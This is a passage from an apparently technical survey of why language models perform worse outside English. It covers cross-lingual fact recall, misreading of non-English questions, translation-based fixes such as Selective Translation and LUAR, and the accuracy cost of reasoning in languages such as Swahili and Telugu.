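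The measured transfer rate was also much lower for Persian subjects (25.0%) than for internationally known ones (41.5%), but the Persian figure is based on only six correct answers. The model got only about 24 of the 114 Persian facts right in English, no more than it would get by guessing. The English text mentioned a typical Persian subject only 284 times, and the model had probably never learned most of these facts.

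Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, went the other way and inserted 2,048 invented facts into the training text, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared about 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each of two languages. They then measured how much each appearance helped the model answer questions in language A:

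accuracy in A = α + β(A) · appearances in A + β(B) · appearances in B

transfer score = 100 · β(B) / β(A)

A score of 100% means that a fact's appearance in the other language is as useful as one in the language of the question. English and Arabic scored 0.9% in a model with 360 million parameters, so 1,000 appearances in the other language were about as useful as nine in the language of the question. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 5.9%. These values are approximate because the formula treats every appearance as equally useful, although later ones add less.

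To find the cause, Gaber and colleagues made a second copy of English with the same grammar and words but a separate set of tokens. Even the larger model could not recall any facts in one copy that it had learned in the other. Since only the tokens differed, the model had never connected the two versions of a word. When they forced matching tokens to share half of their embedding, the list of numbers that a model stores for each token, the score rose to 82.7%.

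A shared script seems to help recall because names keep the same tokens. "Tobias Meister" is spelled the same in German and Spanish, but a Korean question uses different tokens for the name. Shared letters are not enough, though, since writing Arabic in Latin letters left the score at about zero. Replacing each Arabic word with its English dictionary equivalent, while keeping the Arabic word order, raised the score from 0.9% to 12.6%. When the dictionary was shuffled so that the words no longer matched in meaning, the score was only 3.0%.

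The activation-patching experiments seem to contradict these results, since they found that models share concepts such as "book" between languages. But a model reads about books constantly in every large language and can learn that the words match, while it has far less evidence for matching a new company's name across languages. Gaber and colleagues' models were also much smaller than current ones and answered without reasoning, so the near-zero scores probably overstate the problem in a model such as GPT-4o.

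### When the local language is the better route

Asking in English works less well for some facts because most of the relevant text is in another language. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used a language model to label 5.6 million examples by cultural content, region and language. Cultural content made up 65% of a multilingual pretraining sample, 12% of a fine-tuning set and less than 1% of a set of reasoning examples, nearly all of which were mathematics. Human annotators often disagreed about what counts as cultural, so the figures are rough, but the decline is very large. In a later paper, Mofakhami and colleagues cite this work as evidence that knowledge about a region appears more often in the language spoken there. A model may therefore be trained on a good deal of Telugu text about Telugu weddings but on almost no examples of reasoning about them.

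Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to separate this local advantage from a model's general weakness in the local language. They gave about 80 models two sets of exam questions in thirteen languages and in English. One set was on general subjects, and the other was on local culture. A statistical model estimated each model's ability on each set, using a scale that allows for the difficulty of the questions:

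*P*(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

general gap = ability in the local language − ability in English, on general questions

cultural gap = the same difference on cultural questions

local advantage = cultural gap − general gap

| Languages | General gap | Cultural gap | Local advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | +0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | +0.70 |
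| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | +0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | +0.77 |

If a model had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly in English, the gaps for Telugu and Nepali would lower its chance in the local language to about 23% on a general question and 43% on a cultural one. For Chinese and French, the local language was better than English on cultural questions. It was also better in most cases for the four commercial models in the study, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which lose less accuracy in other languages.

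The local advantage was positive in 98% of the combinations of model and language, but the design favours this result. The general questions were translated from English into the local languages, while the cultural questions were translated from the local languages into English. If translation makes questions a little harder, it lowers the local score on the general set and the English score on the cultural set, and both effects increase the apparent local advantage. Native speakers removed poor translations from the cultural set, which limits the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

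*CulturALL* (2026), a test of tasks set in particular cultures, found a similar pattern but did not correct for general ability in this way. A model scored about 44.5% on the original questions and 36.4% on their English translations. Here too, translation may have removed details the model needed and made the facts harder for it to recall.

Models can sometimes choose a better language to reason in. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, compared several ways of prompting models on ECLeKTic. Scores were 6 points higher than for direct answers when models reasoned in the question's language, 9 points higher when they went through English, and 15 points higher when they were asked to consider where the fact came from and then choose a language. This last prompt did slightly better than telling the model which language the fact came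 from (53.1% against 51.0%). The gains came without new training or web search, so the models must already have stored many of the facts they failed to give when asked directly.

### Recall inside reasoning tests

Many tests of reasoning also require facts, so a lower score in one language doesn't necessarily mean worse reasoning. For the question about Nyerere's age, the chance of a correct answer is roughly

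*P*(correct) = *P*(recall the birth year) · *P*(subtract correctly)

Suppose a question requires a model to recall a year and then subtract. If the model recalls the year 95% of the time in English and 60% in Swahili, and subtracts correctly 98% of the time in both, it would score 93% in English and 59% in Swahili, although its arithmetic is equally good in both. MGSM largely avoids this problem because its questions supply the numbers, but MMLU questions on law, medicine or history often depend on a fact that the model must recall.

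The difference may explain a result in *DeepSEA* (2026), a set of tests for Southeast Asian languages. Reasoning in English instead of the local language helped more on IndoMMLU, a collection of Indonesian exam questions, than on the mathematics test MGSM. *DeepSEA* suggests that scientific reasoning is more sensitive than mathematics to the language of the prompt. English may also have made the scientific facts easier to recall, since the models probably read most of their science in English. If so, reasoning in English could lower scores on questions about Indonesian customs.

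Recall also complicates the common method of diagnosing errors by translating a question into English and checking whether the model then gets it right. If a model solves the problem about Asha's oranges only after translation, it probably misread the Swahili or reasoned badly in it. But if it gives Nyerere's age only after translation, it may have understood the Swahili and failed to recall his birth year. Translation could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one if the fact appears mainly in Swahili text.

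## Understanding the question

If a model fails a school mathematics problem but solves it once it is translated into English, the model most likely misunderstood the original question, because school problems require little recall and most reasoning models write their traces in English whatever the language of the question. In *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?*, Kang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) used such problems to measure how much accuracy a model loses by misunderstanding the question.

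### Splitting the gap into three parts

Kang and colleagues divide a model's work into understanding, reasoning and generation. The model first works out what the question means, often by restating it in English at the start of its trace. It then reasons in English and writes the answer in the user's language.

One example is a Korean problem about a candle that gets 2 centimetres shorter every hour and burns from 1 pm to 5 pm. The answer is 8 centimetres. Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, misread "candle" as "matchstick" and "every hour" as "every minute". It counted 240 minutes, multiplied by 2 and got 480 centimetres. The arithmetic was right, and the trace even included the possibility that the model had misunderstood the question.

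To measure such losses, they repaired one stage at a time. For understanding, they wrote the first lines of the model's trace, which stated that the model understood the question as follows and then gave the correct English text from the test. The model continued from there, with the Swahili question still in its prompt. For generation, they took the final answer from the trace instead of the reply. If a model reaches 15 in its English trace but garbles the Swahili reply, this recovers the 15. They could not repair the reasoning directly, so they attributed the rest of the gap to it.

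The two repairs affect each other, so the value of one depends on whether the other is already in place. On the Swahili problems, taking Qwen3-1.7B's answers from its traces raised accuracy only from 7.2% to 8.3%, because few traces contained a right answer. Once the model had the translation, the same step raised accuracy from 67.7% to 79.5%. It was therefore worth either 1.1 or 11.8 points. The Shapley method, which comes from game theory and divides a joint gain among the contributors, takes the average over both orders:

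gap = *S*(best language) − *S*(none)

understanding = ½ · [(*S*(U) − *S*(none)) + (*S*(U+T) − *S*(T))]

generation = ½ · [(*S*(T) − *S*(none)) + (*S*(U+T) − *S*(U))]

reasoning = gap − understanding − generation

*S* is accuracy in the language under study, except that *S*(best language) is the model's unrepaired accuracy in its best language. U stands for the translation and T for taking the answer from the trace. Negative contributions count as zero.

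The clearest case is Qwen3-4B on the Swahili version of PolyMath's easiest level, which has 125 school word problems per language. The model scored 29.3% without help, 88.0% with the translation, 31.7% with answers taken from the trace and 90.1% with both. In English it scored 96.5%. This gives

gap = 96.5 − 29.3 = 67.2

understanding = ½ · [(88.0 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 31.7)] = 58.55

generation = ½ · [(31.7 − 29.3) + (90.1 − 88.0)] = 2.25

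reasoning = 67.2 − 58.55 − 2.25 = 6.4

Misreading the question accounts for 87% of the gap in Swahili. The model could do nearly all of the mathematics but often misinterpreted the problem.

### Other languages, models and levels

The same formulas, applied to Qwen3-4B's scores in other languages, give the following points on the same problems.

| Language | Gap | Understanding | Generation | Reasoning (the remainder) |
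|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 67.2 | 58.6 | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Telugu | 26.6 | 18.1 | 1.3 | 7.2 |
| Bengali | 13.3 | 11.4 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Thai | 11.4 | 7.1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Japanese | 11.2 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 5.1 |
| German | 8.5 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 6.7 |

Understanding failures account for most of the gap in languages where it is large, but in German, where the gap is small, most of it falls into the remainder. Kang and colleagues conclude that understanding failures cause most of the gap overall. They weight each language by the size of its gap, so Swahili alone supplies 44% of the total over the nine languages other than English. Understanding failures account for about 71% of the total gap with Swahili and 59% without it, so the conclusion holds, though less strongly than the Swahili example suggests.

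The remaining gap in German probably has little to do with reasoning. With the translation, the model has the same English text and reasons in English for both versions of a problem, yet all five main models scored between 3 and 11 points lower on the German versions than on the English ones. The German text may be the cause. Hämmerl, Dementieva and colleagues (2026) found translation errors in some non-English versions of PolyMath when they extended it to 18 more languages for *PluraMath*.

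Larger models needed the translation less. The table gives accuracy on the same problems for the five main models.

| Model | English | Swahili | Swahili with translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 7.2 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.5 | 29.3 | 88.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.3 | 61.3 | 93.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 95.2 | 73.3 | 92.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 96.0 | 78.7 | 88.8 |

All five models do well on these problems in English, but their Swahili scores range from 7% to 79%. Increasing model size from 1.7 billion to 14 billion parameters added about 5 points in English and 66 in Swahili. Much of the larger model's improvement here therefore comes from being better able to read Swahili.

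Reasoning did not account for more of the gap between English and Swahili on harder problems. On PolyMath's medium level, which consists mostly of exam questions, Qwen3-4B's English score fell to 74.7%, while its Swahili score rose to 45.6%. The Swahili score rose because words make up less of the text in medium problems, and formulas look the same in every language. When Kang and colleagues removed formulas and numbers, 88% of the text remained at the easy level and 46% at the medium level. On competition problems, the translation raised the Swahili score from 28.8% to 50.4%, close to the English score of 53.9%.

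### How well a model translates and how well it solves

If misreading is the main problem, models should do best in the languages they translate well. To test this, Kang and colleagues had the five models translate a standard set of sentences from ten languages into English, and GPT-4.1 graded the translations from 0 to 100. The grades had a correlation of 0.951 with each model's accuracy in the language, measured as a share of its best accuracy. This doesn't establish that misreading causes the lower accuracy, because a model that has read a lot of Telugu will probably be better at both translating Telugu and solving problems in it.

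In *TAPO*, Huang, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared individual problems instead of whole languages. They ran Qwen2.5-3B, a small model from 2024, 100 times on MGSM and kept only the problems it solved more than 90% of the time in English. For each non-English version, they compared the average quality of the model's own translation with the model's accuracy. The correlation was 0.583, so better translations went with more right answers even though the model could do the mathematics. This figure pools all the languages, so differences between them may account for some of the relationship.

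A model can also misread a problem and still answer it correctly. Huang and colleagues give a Swahili problem about a robe that takes 2 bolts of blue fibre and half as much white fibre. After some training on Swahili problems, their model read it as a problem about bird cages. It kept the 2 and the "half as much" and correctly answered 3, so the formulas above would count this problem as understood.

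### What the translation repairs

Kang and colleagues supplied the test's own English text, which at the easy level was usually the original that translators had put into Swahili. The repair therefore corrects both the model's misreading and any mistakes by the translators. If a Swahili problem is mistranslated, a fluent speaker would get it wrong too, but the formulas would still count it as a failure of the model. The original English wording may also help because these are well-known problems that a model may have seen in training.

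In practice, nobody has the original English, so a translator has to work from the Swahili. When GPT-4.1 translated the questions, Qwen3-4B averaged 89.4% over the ten languages, compared with 91.9% on the test's own English. For Telugu, it scored 80.5% instead of 87.7%. Some of that 7-point gap comes from GPT-4.1's mistakes, and some may come from faults in the Telugu questions that no translator could fix.

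The small share for reasoning also applies only to reasoning in English. The study gives little evidence of how well the same models would reason in Swahili. It covers only mathematics and science, and none of its models has more than 20 billion parameters. There is some evidence that misreading matters elsewhere. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026) tested five models on evidence in languages other than English, and all five understood it less well than English evidence. The loss was generally larger for languages with fewer resources, and the best models in English did not necessarily lose the least.

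### Detecting a misread question

A model that could tell when it had misread a question could ask for a translation or decline to answer. To get examples of misread questions, Kang and colleagues counted a question as misread if the model got it wrong without a translation and right with one, and as understood if the model got it right without one. They left out questions that the model got wrong both times.

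They then compared five ways to detect misread questions. They asked the model whether it had understood the question, had GPT-4.1-mini judge this from the question and the trace, and measured the average confidence with which the model chose each token of its trace. The other two detectors, a text classifier and a probe, learned from labelled examples. The classifier read the question and the trace, and the probe, a small network, read the model's hidden state at the end of the trace. The table gives each detector's balanced accuracy on the easy problems, which is the average of the share of misread questions it catches and the share of understood questions it passes.

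| Detector | Qwen3-4B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at each language's failure rate | 66.2 | 53.4 |
| Asking the model itself | 61.6 | 50.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini reading the trace | 71.7 | 51.9 |
| Average token confidence | 77.8 | 70.1 |
| Text classifier | 85.2 | 66.2 |
| Probe of the hidden state | 85.5 | 75.4 |

Asking the model was no better than guessing. In a follow-up paper, *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning*, Kang and Kim (2026) found that models often expressed doubt about a question in their traces and then gave a confident final answer, so a user who sees only the answer gets no warning.

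The probe did worse on GPT-OSS-20B, which misread fewer questions, and for that model it did little better than guessing on science questions. The labels are also noisy, because the models' output is partly random. If a model solves a hard problem 70% of the time, with or without a translation, then in 21% of cases it will fail on the first attempt and succeed on the second, and the problem will be wrongly labelled as misread. A detector trained on such labels may learn to recognise difficult problems as well as misread ones.

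### Selective Translation

Kang and colleagues use the probe in a method called Selective Translation. The model first works through the problem as usual. If the probe flags the trace, GPT-4.1 translates the problem and the model starts a new trace that begins with the translation.

With Qwen3-4B, this raised average accuracy on the easy problems from 81.1% to 88.0% while translating 19.3% of the questions. Translating every question raised it to 89.4%. The probe flagged 86% of the Swahili questions, 38% of the Telugu ones and fewer than 2% of the English ones. Accuracy on the Swahili questions rose from 29.3% to 81.3%, which accounts for three quarters of the average gain. On science questions, average accuracy rose only from 72.7% to 74.3%, while translating every question raised it to 76.5%.

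Translating only the Swahili and Telugu questions would have done about as well as Selective Translation. This simpler rule translates 20% of the questions, and the published scores imply averages of 87.8% on the easy problems and 74.9% on the science questions. It needs no detector and never solves a problem twice. On the easy problems, Selective Translation took about 35% longer per question than no translation, mainly because the model had to start again on flagged questions. Stopping early would save some of that time, and a probe that used only the first 2,048 tokens of the trace gave an average of 87.6%.

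The detector could still be useful when a question's language alone is a poor guide to whether the model will understand it, for example when the model reads that language well in some subjects and badly in others. But it can also trigger unnecessary translation. Kang and Kim found that Selective Translation with Qwen3-8B sent 63.5% of the *English* competition problems to the translator. Since the model didn't have to read a foreign language, the detector was probably reacting to the problems' difficulty.

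Their alternative, LUAR, trains the model to call the translator itself partway through its reasoning. For each training question, the model makes four attempts without a translation and four with one. If the translation leads to at least two more right answers, the question counts as needing it. In reinforcement learning, a right answer earns a reward of 1, plus 0.1 if the model called the translator when the question needed it, or minus 0.1 if it called the translator unnecessarily. A wrong answer earns nothing.

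The training questions were in Arabic, Thai and Swahili. On three levels of PolyMath and a set of science questions in ten languages, LUAR raised Qwen3-4B's average from 44.9% to 54.4% while translating 20.3% of the questions. Selective Translation reached 52.7% while translating 35.5%, and translating every question reached 55.4%. The same reinforcement learning without a translator reached 46.0%, so some of LUAR's gain comes from practice in solving problems.

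The model also learned to request translations in languages outside the training set, though not equally well in each. On the easy problems in Zulu, accuracy rose from 8.0% to 87.2%, almost as high as with every question translated. In Yoruba it rose from 8.5% to 56.3%, but translating everything gave 78.4%, so the model did not request a translation for many questions it could not understand. LUAR cost about $0.0018 per question, compared with $0.0039 for translating everything, partly because its traces were shorter. The translator in all of these experiments was GPT-4.1, a far stronger model than Qwen3-4B. Anyone who can use GPT-4.1 to translate a question could also ask it for the answer, and neither paper compares the two approaches.

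### Translating every question first

The idea of translating a problem before solving it is older than reasoning models. *Is Translation All You Need?* (2024) tested several versions of this approach on MGSM with the ChatGPT of the time. The table gives the percentage of problems solved. In the first two columns, the question stayed in its original language and only the language of the reasoning changed. In the last two, a separate system first translated the question into English. NLLB is an open translation model from Meta.

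| Language | Own-language reasoning | English reasoning | Google Translate | NLLB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 66.0 | 74.8 | 76.8 | 70.0 |
| Swahili | 49.2 | 58.0 | 73.6 | 61.2 |
| Thai | 28.4 | 51.6 | 76.0 | 44.4 |
| Telugu | 10.0 | 26.0 | 67.2 | 55.2 |
| Average of ten languages | 49.9 | 61.1 | 73.9 | 61.0 |

Reasoning in English helped, but a good translation of the question helped more. In Telugu, translation raised accuracy from 26.0% to 67.2%. With Google Translate, accuracy in these four languages lay within a ten-point range, which fits the later finding that most of the gap comes from reading the question. A poor translation could lower accuracy, though. In Thai, NLLB's translations led to a lower score than letting ChatGPT read the Thai and reason in English.

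A model can also translate the question itself, but a small model that misreads Swahili will usually mistranslate it too. Huang and colleagues found that telling Qwen2.5-3B to translate each problem before solving it was only marginally better than telling it to reason in English. Translations by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a much stronger model, helped considerably more. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that even frontier models translate much worse in low-resource languages.

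Huang and colleagues therefore trained the model to translate better. Their method rewards the translation for its overlap with a correct English version and, separately, rewards the reasoning for reaching the right answer. A single combined score could penalize sound reasoning that followed a mediocre translation. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B solved 13.2% of the Swahili problems. Rewarding only right answers raised this to 40.9%, and adding the translation reward raised it to 49.0%. The translation reward barely changed the average over all eleven languages (from 76.4% to 77.1%), so it helped most where the model's understanding had been worst.

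A prompt can be translated in full or only in part, for example by translating the background text but not the question. In *Beyond English* (2025), translating only selected parts consistently beat both full translation and no translation. According to *How and Where to Translate?* (2025), the best choice of parts depends on factors including the task, the language, the quality of the translation, the tokenizer and the model.

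### Whether stronger models still benefit

Translating a question helps most when a model understands the original poorly, so the benefit should shrink as models improve. Lim, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Which Language Should a Skeleton Speak?* with three sizes of Qwen2.5 on MGSM. They translated the questions with Google Translate but always had the models write their reasoning in the user's language, so only the language of the question changed. In Swahili, translation raised accuracy from 16.0% to 63.1% for the 7-billion-parameter model, from 45.0% to 74.5% for the 14-billion model and from 68.0% to 85.5% for the 72-billion model. In Spanish, it added 3.6 points for the smallest model and made no difference for the largest. In Chinese, it lowered the largest model's score by 2.8 points. The study counted only replies in the requested language, which could favour either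 condition.

*No One Fits All*, by Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026), shows a similar pattern in a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Translating the Global-MMLU questions raised the model's score from 39.0% to 61.6% in Yoruba and from 71.7% to 79.2% in Swahili, but changed it by less than one point in Chinese, Spanish and German. The average gain over ten languages was 9.2 points, but more than half of that came from Korean, and without Korean the average is 4.9 points. DeepSeek scored only 36.1% in Korean without translation. This is more likely due to a fault in collecting its answers than to an inability to read Korean, because Qwen3-4B, a far smaller model, answered about 75% of the Korean science questions correctly in Kang and colleagues' study.

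Wu and colleagues also trained a small classifier to choose between the direct answer and the translated one. It scored 82.3%, compared with 81.7% for always translating. The classifier needs both answers as input, so it roughly doubles the computation for a gain of 0.6 points. It chose translation most often where the translations were worst. Those questions came mainly from languages the model handled poorly, such as Yoruba, so even a rough English translation worked better than the original.

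The strongest evidence against translating first comes from Hämmerl and colleagues, who found that it rarely helped on their test. Native speakers with degrees in mathematics or computer science checked the questions, which range from school problems to olympiad level in languages such as Amharic, Tatar and Upper Sorbian. Open models answered each question in the question's language, then with an instruction to reason in English, and then from a machine translation. Neither the instruction nor the translation brought consistent gains. How well a model translated a language was also almost unrelated to how much it gained from reasoning in English (a correlation of 0.11).

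Several features of the experiment made a gain hard to find. Replies were limited to about 2,000 tokens, and models often ran out before finishing. When Kang and colleagues let Qwen3-4B write up to 32,768 tokens, it averaged nearly 2,600 on the *easy* PolyMath problems. Most of the models scored around 10% or less even in high-resource languages, so understanding the question better would often not have been enough for them to solve it in the space allowed. The translator was NLLB, the weaker of the two in the ChatGPT experiment, and it translated each question back into the language the team had made it from, which was Russian for Tatar and German for Upper Sorbian. The results suggest that translation can't replace ability or room to reason, but they don't contradict the large gains on easier problems.

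Outside mathematics, the wording of a text can matter as much as its facts, and translation may lose some of it. *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026) tested a Llama model on judging claims in Romanian. Translating the claims into English raised its accuracy from 17.9% to 50.5%, still far below the 80% it reached on the English originals. In *Language Ideologies in a Multilingual Society* (2026), models classified Luxembourgish news comments by the attitudes to language they expressed. Machine translation into English raised GPT-5's score from 0.797 to 0.829 but lowered DeepSeek's from 0.762 to 0.743, and translations corrected by people were no better.

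None of these comparisons includes the strongest current models. *DeepSEA* found that, of the models it tested, the results of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model in 2025, changed least when the reasoning switched from English to the question's language. Anthropic reports that its strongest current model scores almost as well on Global-MMLU in English as it does even in Yoruba, so translating the questions into English could raise its score very little on that test.

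## The language of the reasoning trace

The experiments on misreading changed only the language of the question and kept the reasoning in English, so they could not measure any loss from reasoning in Swahili or Telugu. To measure that loss, researchers compare English-only reasoning, in which the question and the trace are both in English, with English-pivot reasoning, in which only the trace is in English, and in-language reasoning, in which neither is. For Swahili, the drop in performance from English-only to English-pivot reasoning shows the loss from reading the question in Swahili, and the further drop to in-language reasoning shows the loss from working through the steps in Swahili.

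### Why models drift into English

Very little training is enough to make a multilingual model reason in English. *Crosslingual Reasoning through Test-Time Scaling* (Yong, Adilazuarda et al., 2025) studied the s1 models, Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned on 1,000 English questions with long English traces. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 answered Japanese, Russian, Thai and Chinese mathematics problems in the language of the question, even when the prompt contained eight worked examples in English. After fine-tuning, it replied mostly in English, and at least 92.5% of the sentences in its traces were entirely English.

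Most of the other sentences followed a pattern that Yong and colleagues call quote-and-think, in which the model quotes a phrase from the question and then works out in English what it means. For the problem about a robe that takes 2 rolls of blue fibre and half as much white, s1 quoted the Japanese phrase for "half of that", decided that "that" meant the blue fibre, and noted a different wording that would have changed the answer. So the model still used its Japanese to read the question, although it reasoned in English.

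Models tend to reason in the languages of their training traces, even when told to use another. In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on traces from its larger model R1, mostly in English and Chinese. When they gave it French problems and told it to think in French, 97% of its reasoning was in English. When they did the same in Japanese, 80% was in Chinese and only 9% in Japanese. With Swahili, 75% was in English. But the model thought in Russian, Bengali and Telugu when told to, so the amount of text in a language does not predict whether a model will reason in it when asked.

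The wording of the request or the type of question may also matter. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, asked the same model general-knowledge questions with a differently worded instruction. It again failed to reason in French when asked, and this time it mostly failed to reason in Bengali too. Some models start in the right language and then switch. Bajpai and Chakraborty (2025), in *Multilingual Test-Time Scaling via Initial Thought Transfer*, saw two small DeepSeek models change to English partway through, even when the whole prompt was in another language.

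### Language forcing on school problems

Language forcing controls the language of the trace more reliably than an instruction does. The researcher writes the first words of the trace, such as a Swahili translation of "Okay, let me try to figure this out", and the model usually continues in that language. Yong and colleagues combined this with a translated system prompt, an instruction to use only the chosen language, and a translated "Wait" added at the end of the trace to make the model continue. With all four, the 14-billion-parameter s1 model wrote about 98% of its trace in the requested language.

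Yong and colleagues then gave this model MGSM questions in eleven languages and forced it to reason about them in each of the eleven. The table gives the percentage of problems it solved for some combinations of question language and trace language. The model solved 94.4% when both the question and the trace were in English.

| Language | Question in this language, English trace | English question, trace in this language | Both in this language |
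|---|---|---|---|
| French | 88.4 | 94.8 | 88.0 |
| Chinese | 89.6 | 96.8 | 89.2 |
| Thai | 89.2 | 94.8 | 86.4 |
| Bengali | 86.8 | 93.2 | 79.2 |
| Telugu | 60.0 | 84.0 | 54.4 |
| Swahili | 59.6 | 84.0 | 44.4 |

In French and Chinese, the language of the trace made almost no difference. In Swahili, it cost 10.4 points when the question was in English and 15.2 when the question was in Swahili too. The averaging that Kang and colleagues used to divide the gap between understanding and generation also works here:

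loss from the question = ½ · [(94.4 − 59.6) + (84.0 − 44.4)] = 37.2

loss from the trace = ½ · [(94.4 − 84.0) + (59.6 − 44.4)] = 12.8

On school problems, reading the question in Swahili lowered this model's performance about three times as much as reasoning in Swahili did. In Telugu, reading the question lowered it four times as much as reasoning did (32.0 versus 8.0).

Reasoning in low-resource languages also took more computation. Traces in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu often exceeded 3,000 tokens, and reasoning in Swahili took about 3.5 times as much computation as reasoning in French. Across the eleven languages, token count and accuracy had a correlation of −0.81. This doesn't show that long traces cause errors, because the languages that need the most tokens also have the least training text.

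### Longer thinking

Yong and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from reasoning at greater length in English. Raising the limit on the trace from 500 to 8,000 tokens increased the 14-billion-parameter model's average on the non-English problems by 9.4 points, but the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained only 1.8 points. The fine-tuning and long traces together raised the larger model's Swahili score from 40.4% to 55.6%, so English reasoning practice helps with Swahili questions. Bajpai and Chakraborty found that the gains from longer thinking differ a great deal between languages. In low-resource languages, the opening steps of their models' traces varied more from one attempt to the next and differed more from those in English.

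Most of the gain was in the subjects covered by the training traces. On Global-MMLU, longer thinking added 11.5 points in science and mathematics but at most 3.2 in any other field. In medicine, accuracy was 73.0% with 500 thinking tokens and 71.0% with 8,000. On an English test about food customs, longer thinking clearly lowered the score. More reasoning doesn't supply facts the model can't recall, and it gives the model more chances to replace a correct first answer with a wrong one.

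### Competition mathematics

Forcing reduces accuracy more on harder problems. Qi and colleagues compared a plain instruction with forcing on three tests in eleven languages. AIME is an American competition for strong secondary-school students, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. The table shows the percentage of traces in the requested language and the percentage of correct answers.

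| Model and test | Instruction: language | Instruction: accuracy | Forcing: language | Forcing: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-32B, MGSM | 94.0 | 70.2 | 98.8 | 71.7 |
| R1-Distill-32B, GPQA | 42.3 | 40.3 | 96.6 | 33.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B, AIME | 46.3 | 25.5 | 97.9 | 17.0 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, MGSM | 83.1 | 75.4 | 98.6 | 71.9 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, GPQA | 32.8 | 53.6 | 94.7 | 39.8 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B, AIME | 32.9 | 44.8 | 95.8 | 29.6 |

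On AIME, both models lost about a third of their correct answers. The MGSM rows understate the loss in accuracy because the models already mostly followed the instruction there, so forcing changed little.

*Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (Barua, Eisape et al., 2025) is the most detailed study of how the reasoning language affects accuracy. It tested English-only, English-pivot and in-language reasoning for Chinese, French, Japanese, Afrikaans, Thai, Latvian, Marathi, Telugu and Swahili. The hardest test was the 60 AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, which each model attempted five times. A reply counted as correct only if the answer was right and at least 90% of the text was in the required language.

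The researchers isolated the effect of size by comparing four R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, all with the same post-training. With English-pivot reasoning, larger models came close to their English-only scores in the high- and mid-resource languages, but remained well below them in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili. With in-language reasoning, they did not come close to those scores in any language. Switching the 32-billion-parameter model's trace from English to the user's language lowered accuracy by 28.8 percentage points on average. When reasoning in the user's language, this model scored no higher in any language than the 7-billion-parameter model working entirely in English. In-language scores in Marathi, Telugu and Swahili stayed near zero at every size.

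The same gap appears in larger models from other families. The table gives AIME scores for NVIDIA's Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B, which solved 69.7% of the problems in English.

| Language | English-pivot | In-language |
|---|---|---|
| French | 69.7 | 47.3 |
| Chinese | 70.7 | 41.0 |
| Japanese | 68.7 | 28.0 |
| Thai | 66.0 | 20.3 |
| Swahili | 65.7 | 12.0 |
| Telugu | 56.7 | 9.3 |
| Average of nine languages | 65.5 | 24.7 |

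Replies in the wrong language explain little of this, since at least 92% of Nemotron's in-language traces passed the language check in five of these six languages, and 86% did in French. They matter more for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which scored only 6.0% in Japanese. Three quarters of its Japanese traces failed the check, often because it switched to Chinese.

The limit on reply length probably explains a good part of the accuracy lost in Telugu. Barua and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens. R1-Distill-32B's English traces on AIME averaged 12,100 tokens, and its tokenizer uses about seven tokens of Telugu for each token of English, so a Telugu trace with the same content would take about 85,000 tokens. The Telugu traces averaged 31,100 tokens, so most must have reached the limit, either because the model had more to write or because it was repeating itself. But French traces averaged only 7,700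 tokens, and accuracy in French still fell a lot, so a higher limit would not remove the whole gap.

The low-resource scores also depend on the choice of models. Yong and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-14B solved 40.4% of the Swahili MGSM problems, while its R1-Distill version, which DeepSeek trained on R1's traces, solved 22.4%. Part of the distilled model's apparent inability to reason in Swahili may come from losing some of its Swahili during this training.

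### Two separate losses

Kang and colleagues found that misreading the question accounted for 87% of the gap between English and Swahili in Qwen3-4B. Nemotron's scores seem to contradict this. Its score on the AIME problems fell by only 4.0 points when it read them in Swahili, and by another 53.7 when it also reasoned in Swahili.

The findings are compatible because they concern different losses. The 87% figure applies only when the reasoning trace is in English. Reasoning in the language of the question adds another loss, which is modest on school problems and very large on competition problems.

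The size of each loss depends on the model and the task. Larger models read Swahili much better, so they lose less when the question is in Swahili. Harder problems need longer traces, so the loss from reasoning in the question's language grows, and one reason may be that errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 99.5% of the time in English and 98% in Swahili, it completes ten steps without error 95% of the time in English and 82% in Swahili. For a hundred steps, the figures are 61% and 13%. This is only an illustration, because real models can correct their mistakes.

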